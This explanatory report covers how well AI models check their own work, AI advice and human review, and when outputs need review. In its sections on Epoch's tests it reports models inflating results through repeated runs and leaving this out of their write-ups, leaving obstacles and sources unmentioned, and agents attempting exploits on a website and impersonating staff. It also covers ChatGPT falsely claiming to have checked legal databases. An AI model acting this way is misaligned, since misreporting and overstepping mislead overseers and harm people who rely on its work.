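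*REIN* (2026) reports a repair rate directly, so it doesn't have to be worked out from averages. Its system was trained both to reflect on a draft and to decline to answer. The system repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). With this mix of drafts, reflection helps if the repair rate is more than 3.3 times the spoil rate, and here it was about 12 times. The system didn't repair the other 89% of wrong drafts, though it withheld some of them.

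### Checks before the first answer

All these figures leave out any checking a model does before it states its first candidate answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of about 10,700 tokens before that point and 3,700 after it. If the model catches an early mistake, the result counts as a better first answer, not as a correction. The finding that training mostly improves first answers therefore doesn't show whether the model reasons better or checks better along the way.

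Some evidence suggests that early checks are more effective. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts into models' reasoning to signal that it contained an error. Within the first solution, the models made a real correction 67.1% of the time and a fake one 32.4% of the time. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct became the main responses. Models don't normally get such hints, and *FoE* found that reflection without them removed only a very small part of the errors.

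Some written checks seem to add nothing. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, prevented five models from writing "wait" whenever the word had a low probability. This shortened the output by 8.4% to 18.7% and left accuracy nearly unchanged. They reasoned that models tend to be unsure whether to continue or reflect just before they reaffirm a correct step, so a low-probability "wait" often leads to nothing new.

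Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, also found that most of the "double-checks" after an answer were shallow and seldom led to a real revision. But when they explicitly drew out fuller reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, the model got 43 of them right. It might have solved some of these on any second attempt. Either way, a failed check didn't mean that the model couldn't solve the problem.

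### Training a model to judge its own solutions

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for solving problems and gave no separate reward for checking, so training would encourage checking only if it helped the model solve them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded models for verifying their own answers.

Three sizes of Qwen2.5 were each trained in two ways. One version of each model was rewarded for solving mathematics problems. The other was given problems with its own solutions and rewarded for correctly judging whether each solution was right. Half the solutions in every batch were wrong, so a model that judged every solution right would have been correct only half the time. Both kinds of training used an answer key to assign rewards, but the finished models worked without one.

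The researchers then tested how well the models judged solutions written by another model, and how well they solved problems from six benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging, before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Judging, after training to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging, after training to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| Solving, after training to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
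| Solving, after training to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Tokens per solution, after training to solve | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
| Tokens per solution, after training to judge | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |

Training the models to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's ability to judge solutions and made the middle-sized model worse at it. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging solutions. The largest model fits this conclusion less well, since training it to solve problems raised its judging score by 4.4 percentage points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge.

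Training to judge had a clearer effect on solving. Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and they used fewer tokens. The 7B model needed about a quarter as many.

The models that had learned to judge did worse on some benchmarks, though, which the averages don't show. The 7B model that had learned to judge scored 59.7% on AMC and 11.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 65.3% and 18.1% for the one that had learned to solve. It did better on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The 3B model also did worse on AMC and AIME 2025.

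Learning to judge solutions may help a model solve problems partly because it can judge a solution by working the problem out itself. The researchers think this training also teaches a model when a check is worth making, so that it writes fewer empty checks. To test this, they planted mistakes in the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue. Models trained to judge recovered much more often than the others, while training to solve helped only slightly. This checking happens before the model reaches an answer, so *First Try Matters* would count it as part of the first answer.

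A developer can train a model in both skills. When Chen and colleagues alternated between the two kinds of training, the 7B model's average rose to 40.3%. When they mixed both into every training step, it fell to 37.2%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported gains from training both skills in a single process in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, so mixing them can work. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics and no model larger than 7B.

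### Errors that a model corrects without mentioning them

A model can also correct an error without writing down that it has found one. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. In one case the mistake carried through the whole chain, which ended with an answer of $20, but the model then gave the user the correct answer, $18.

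On altered school word problems, the three models that had learned to reason from R1's solutions gave the right final answer after a wrong chain of thought in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake in writing in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected 42.7% of the mistakes in writing and another 20.1% silently.

The model could still see the question while it wrote its final answer, so it may have solved the problem again without using the chain. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, and by making the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent corrections still occurred in both tests. They also appeared on new problems that weren't in any public benchmark, so the models weren't just recalling published answers.

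Silent correction is much rarer when the mistake is the model's own. The researchers found it in 1.9% or less of all solutions, but many solutions had no mistake to correct. Among solutions with a wrong chain of thought, the rate ranges from zero to about 11%. Tsui found a similar gap between planted and natural mistakes. A model can easily spot a planted mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6, but its own mistakes are more likely to involve something it gets wrong every time.

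To look for an internal error signal, Phan and colleagues used a linear probe, the kind of formula that could predict Gemma's verdict on a trivia answer. The probe used the model's internal state during the final answer to tell whether the model was recovering from a planted error or just reporting correct reasoning, and it was almost perfectly accurate (AUROC of at least 0.996). That score alone is weak evidence, because the two kinds of solution contain different text. The internal state also differed between solutions in which the model recovered and those in which it didn't, which is better evidence because both contained a planted error.

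The researchers then averaged the internal states for each kind of solution and subtracted one average from the other. They call the difference a critique vector, and the words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's internal state raised accuracy on the altered word problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The vector therefore affects whether the model recovers from an error.

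On ordinary problems the vector did much less. The largest of the four models went from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, which is one more problem out of 30. Adding the vector also made Qwen3-4B more likely to find fault with correct solutions. An earlier study that Phan and colleagues cite also found information about correctness inside reasoning models, using probes trained on individual steps. A model may therefore contain information about some errors that doesn't appear in its output, but strengthening this signal doesn't add the knowledge needed to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

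### Proof checkers and the leading models of late 2026

Most of these experiments used small open models, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Kou and colleagues note that they did not test reinforcement learning at that scale. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the closest comparison in *First Try Matters*, confirmed most of its answers, as the smaller models did. But it is a 2025 model, and AIME is much easier than the problems the best models now solve.

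Those problems include open questions in mathematics, for which researchers can't calculate a repair rate because nobody knows the answer. Instead, they often use a proof checker, a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic.

To use a proof checker, someone first has to write the theorem in a formal language such as Lean. The model then writes a proof in the same language. If a step doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof and reports where it failed, and the model can use that report in its next attempt. GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 would have failed this external check.

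With a proof checker, a model can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose it has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt and the attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of having found at least one valid proof, which the checker will identify. The model's own checking can still save a lot of time by reducing the number of failed attempts, but the reliability of the accepted proof doesn't depend on it.

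A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. If someone leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so people still have to read the statement and its definitions. A rejected proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. Most questions people ask chatbots, such as when someone was born or what a government rule requires, have no formal version to prove.

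Leading models also increasingly reason without visible text, which makes a written solution a poorer record of what the model did. Subramani's test showed that GPT-6 Astra can combine several facts before its first token, but it didn't show whether Astra can also check an answer that way. So neither the word "wait" nor the absence of a written check proves whether a model checked its answer. Someone outside the company can still count how many final answers are right, but not how many were corrected by a hidden check.

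## Research tasks and court filings that nobody checked

A competition problem comes with an answer key, and a program can check every step of a formal proof. Research reports and legal briefs have neither, so a mistake in one usually remains until somebody looks for it. People now give whole tasks of this kind to AI agents.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published a test of whether language models could do its staff's work. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

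Epoch graded the results against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to a person's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so the 65% score doesn't mean Epoch could have used 65% of the work as it stood. The models may also have earned their points on the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. They did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

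Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, which was to make a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Someone choosing between them on benchmark results would not have known that one needed much more correction.

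A few tasks from one organisation are a narrow sample, and the standard partly reflects Epoch's house style. But the test measured the quality of a model's first submission, which is what matters for unsupervised work.

### A setup error reported as a finding

One mistake in the October test came from a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study, in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other language models. Astra set too low a limit on how many tokens each model could write, so 22% of the runs were cut off without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

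A mistake like this can change a study's conclusions. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, runs out of tokens on 22 and gets 60 of the other 78 right. Counting the unfinished attempts as wrong gives it 60%, but it was right on 77% of the attempts it finished. Its accuracy with a high enough token limit is probably between the two, because the unfinished attempts are likely to be on harder questions. A low limit also lowers the scores of models that write out long reasoning more than those that write little, so it could reverse a ranking.

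Astra had the information it needed, since it had chosen the limit itself. It could have rerun a few of the blank attempts with a larger budget to see whether answers appeared. This external check would have taken little effort.

A wrong interpretation is harder to catch than a wrong calculation. The 22% figure was presumably accurate, so a reviewer who recalculated it would have found no error. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have had to ask why the answers were missing.

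The November results suggest this was more than bad luck. Hong found that in research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That preference is a problem for a company that has a model review its own drafts before a person sees them. It may be a bias towards familiar-looking text, or it may come from the same poor judgement that made the draft worse. In October, Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, but the model put so much information into the chart that it was hard to read. Epoch's designer drew a simple one. A model that doesn't recognise crowding as a fault will draw a crowded chart and may then rate it above a clean one, regardless of who drew the clean one.

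### Knowing about a problem and leaving it out

Astra apparently missed that its own budget had caused the blanks. In other cases, a model detects a problem but leaves it out of its report. Asking the model to check again may help with a mistake it missed, but does little for an omission, because the model already has the information.

Epoch found omissions of this kind in InnovationEval, a test of whether a model can make a research discovery on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the early results. Epoch picked a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months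 on one AI chip, and no internet access.

Neither model's method came close to SDPO. Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, apparently by copying older methods, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part within the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so a model that repeats a run often enough will eventually get a good score with a useless method. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the new method changes nothing. The best of five runs will average about 52.3, and the best of ten about 53.1. A report that gives only the best of ten scores would, on average, show an improvement of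 about three points that doesn't exist.

The transcripts show both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from different points in its training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work behind the new methods, and described those methods in detail even though they did little. Owen and Bye say these descriptions weren't directly untrue. A reader could have confirmed each sentence and still believed that the model had discovered something.

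Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also didn't mention its influence. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but never mentioned SDPO as its source. Owen and Bye think the model's score came mostly from memory.

They can't tell how much of the inflation in the results came from intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour. A reader can guard against inflated results without knowing the cause. For example, if the log shows ten training runs but the report gives only one score, the reader can ask for the other nine.

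OpenAI tests for a simpler kind of omission, in which a model doesn't mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, but took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

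A missing file can make a correct calculation misleading. Suppose an agent has to total a company's sales from four regional files but can find only three. Even if it adds up the three correctly and checks the sum repeatedly, the manager will think the total covers the whole company unless the report mentions the missing file. Instructions reduce such omissions, so models can evidently report many obstacles that they leave out by default, but this isn't evidence that they were hiding them.

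### Mata v. Avianca

In a New York federal court case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT to check legal research that it had got wrong. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart hit his knee on a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that would help Mata's case. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief and filed it in March 2023 without checking the cases it cited, six of which did not exist.

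Schwartz later gave the court screenshots of his conversation with ChatGPT, and Judge P. Kevin Castel discusses them in his sanctions opinion of June 2023. Schwartz had asked whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and ChatGPT answered yes. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the earlier confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case did exist, in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He also asked whether the other cases were fake, and it answered that they were real and in the same databases.

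ChatGPT had not looked anything up, because the version Schwartz used had no access to either database. Its confirmation of its own answers was weak evidence that they were correct, as were Gemma's assessments of its own trivia answers.

Looking up the citations would have taken minutes. A legal citation gives a volume and a page, and the page cited for *Varghese* belongs to a different decision. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find several of the cases and told the court so two weeks after the brief was filed. In April the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed ChatGPT-generated texts, and Castel described the legal analysis in one of them as "gibberish".

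Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but objected that the lawyers hadn't checked its output and that they stood by the cases after their opponents and the court had questioned whether the cases existed.

Many similar filings have followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. By the end of 2025 it had more than 500 entries, involving both lawyers and people representing themselves. Nobody can use the database to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain fakes, because the total number of such filings is unknown and the database omits fakes that no one noticed. It may also have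 grown partly because courts now know what to look for.

### How an available answer affects the reader

Schwartz doubted the cases enough to ask whether they were real, but he still relied on them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write "I don't know".

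Some of them could ask an AI model for advice. The researchers had chosen questions that this model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. If the advice had been good, following it would have been sensible, and the researchers would have learned little from seeing that people admitted ignorance less often.

In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask an AI for advice. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. People without AI then withheld an answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with it.

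Three later experiments compared people who had money at stake with people who didn't. Among people with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct when AI wasn't available and 9.2% when it was. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

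People with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the threshold set at 50%. In the last two experiments, a reminder of the rule appeared beside every question. In one of these, people could choose whether to ask for advice, and in the other the advice appeared automatically.

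| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice always shown | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When advice was optional, people with money at stake asked for it slightly less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more questions right. But based on the averages in the second row, a person with AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for a person without it.

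Money had a modest effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know", and the effect was similar in size with and without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken it.

The advice in these experiments was nearly always wrong, which makes the results easy to interpret but is also their main weakness as a guide to everyday use, because a typical chatbot does better. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models frequently answered most of the six questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. It is untested whether people give up "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Film trivia for a few cents also gives people less reason to be careful than their job does, although *Mata v. Avianca* suggests that people aren't always careful in a professional setting either.

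The results cast doubt on a common safeguard, in which a person reads the model's answer and approves it. A reviewer who would have written "I don't know" before seeing the answer may feel fairly sure afterwards, without having learned anything reliable. The approval then adds little, because the reviewer's confidence comes from the answer being checked. Reviewers stay more independent if they write down their own answer, or decide what evidence would settle the question, before reading the model's output.

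### Small error rates over long work

The chance of finishing a task without an error falls quickly as the task gets longer, even if each step is very reliable. If each step is 98% reliable and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Now suppose a check at each step catches and repairs half the errors. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps without an error rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The table extends the calculation to better checks and other task lengths.

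| Errors caught at each step | Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| Half | 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

These figures assume that the check never makes a correct step wrong. If it catches half the errors but also makes one correct step in a hundred wrong, reliability is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or 98.02%, and nearly all the benefit disappears.

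The assumption of independence matters even more. At 98% reliability per step, a model makes one error per 50-step task on average, but those errors can be spread across tasks in different ways. If the model misreads its instructions in one task out of 50, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no mistakes in the others, 98% of its tasks are free of errors. If it makes exactly one mistake in every task, no task is free of errors. The figure of 36%, which assumes independent errors, lies between these extremes.

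Errors in real work often share a cause. A single decision, Astra's token budget, spoiled 22% of the runs. Early mistakes can also lead to more mistakes later. Checks aren't independent either. If one review catches half the errors, a second review by the same model will probably catch fewer than half of the rest, because those are errors the model tends to miss.

Some mistakes do no lasting harm, and the model can notice others in time to recover. Epoch's benchmark SpireClimb uses the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, in which a player makes a long series of decisions and sees the result of each one. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at base difficulty and 17% at the hardest setting. One likely reason is that a player can make more mistakes and still win at base difficulty, though the game also demands less skill there. So the 50-step calculation shows how fast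 small error rates can add up, but it isn't a forecast of how often an agent will finish a task.

The reliability of a single step is also easy to overestimate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%.

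The models failed at least once on about 14% of questions, though any single try would have revealed a failure on only about 3%. If they had always failed on the same few questions, the stricter score would have stayed at about 97%. Five independent tries at 97% accuracy would give almost exactly the score observed, since 0.97⁵ is about 86%. The match may be a coincidence, because the variants could have been slightly harder than the originals. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so the drop could well be smaller for text-only work.

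A single good result from an AI agent therefore shows less than it seems to about how reliably the agent does the task. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks mislead in the same way, because they measure how well a model can do and hide how badly it sometimes does.

### Which outputs can go unreviewed

Nobody can review everything an agent produces, and reviewing all of it would remove much of the reason for using one. Whether a particular output needs a review depends on what an error would cost, whether someone can undo it, and whether an external check is available. A rough calculation connects them. A review is worth its cost when

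p × k × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, k is the share of errors that the review would catch in time, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose an agent suggests recipes for a dinner, and one in ten is a dud that wastes $5 of ingredients. A review that catches 90% of the duds saves 45 cents per recipe on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes $2 of someone's time. Now suppose a better model drafts a court filing and invents one citation in a hundred, and each invented citation costs $5,000, the fine in *Mata v. Avianca*. Looking up each citation catches nearly all the invented ones and saves about $50 per citation on average, far more than a few minutes of work costs. The filing needs a review even though its model makes errors a tenth as often.

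L depends partly on whether an error can be undone. An error in a draft does little harm if someone corrects it before the draft goes out, and a programmer can discard a bad change to a separate copy of a program. But a reversible error still does its full damage if nobody notices it. Astra's false finding would have been easy to withdraw on the day it was written, but much harder after other researchers had planned experiments around it.

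An AI agent's actions can take effect before it writes a report for anyone to review. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October 2026, when AI agents in another organisation's safety evaluation attempted exploits on Epoch's website and impersonated staff. They reached no private data. Reading the agents' final reports could not have prevented these actions, so review of such actions has to happen beforehand, through limits on what the agent can do or a requirement that it ask for approval.

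An external check lowers c, usually raises k, and can sometimes replace the human reviewer. But it covers only what it tests. A database search can confirm that a case exists without showing that it supports the lawyer's argument, and a program can pass its tests and still fail on an input nobody thought to include.

Applied to some common kinds of output, the three conditions give roughly these results.

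| Output | Loss if wrong | Can someone undo it? | External check | Can it go unreviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a title | Very small | Yes | None needed | Yes |
| Code in a separate copy of a program | Small until people use it | Yes | Automated tests | Yes, until it goes live |
| Routine chart from known data | Moderate | Yes, before publication | Compare the plotted values with the data | Yes, if software makes the comparison |
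| Citation in a court filing | Large | Hardly, after filing | Look up the case and read it | No |
| Conclusion of an experiment | Large if others rely on it | Slowly | Read the logs and repeat some runs | No |
| Payment to a new supplier | The full amount | Often not | Confirm the details with the supplier | No |

The calculation needs a value for p, and a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for measuring it. An organisation can measure p by having people check a random sample of outputs against an independent source. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to validate their own sorting of replies into answers and admissions of ignorance, but dropped the plan because both models proved unreliable at it.

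A sample with no errors gives less assurance than people may expect. If an agent's true error rate is 6%, a random sample of 50 outputs will contain no errors about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). Fifty outputs without an error are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 6%, but similar evidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). The sample also has to come from the same kind of work the agent will be used for, and the organisation has to repeat the test when the model changes.
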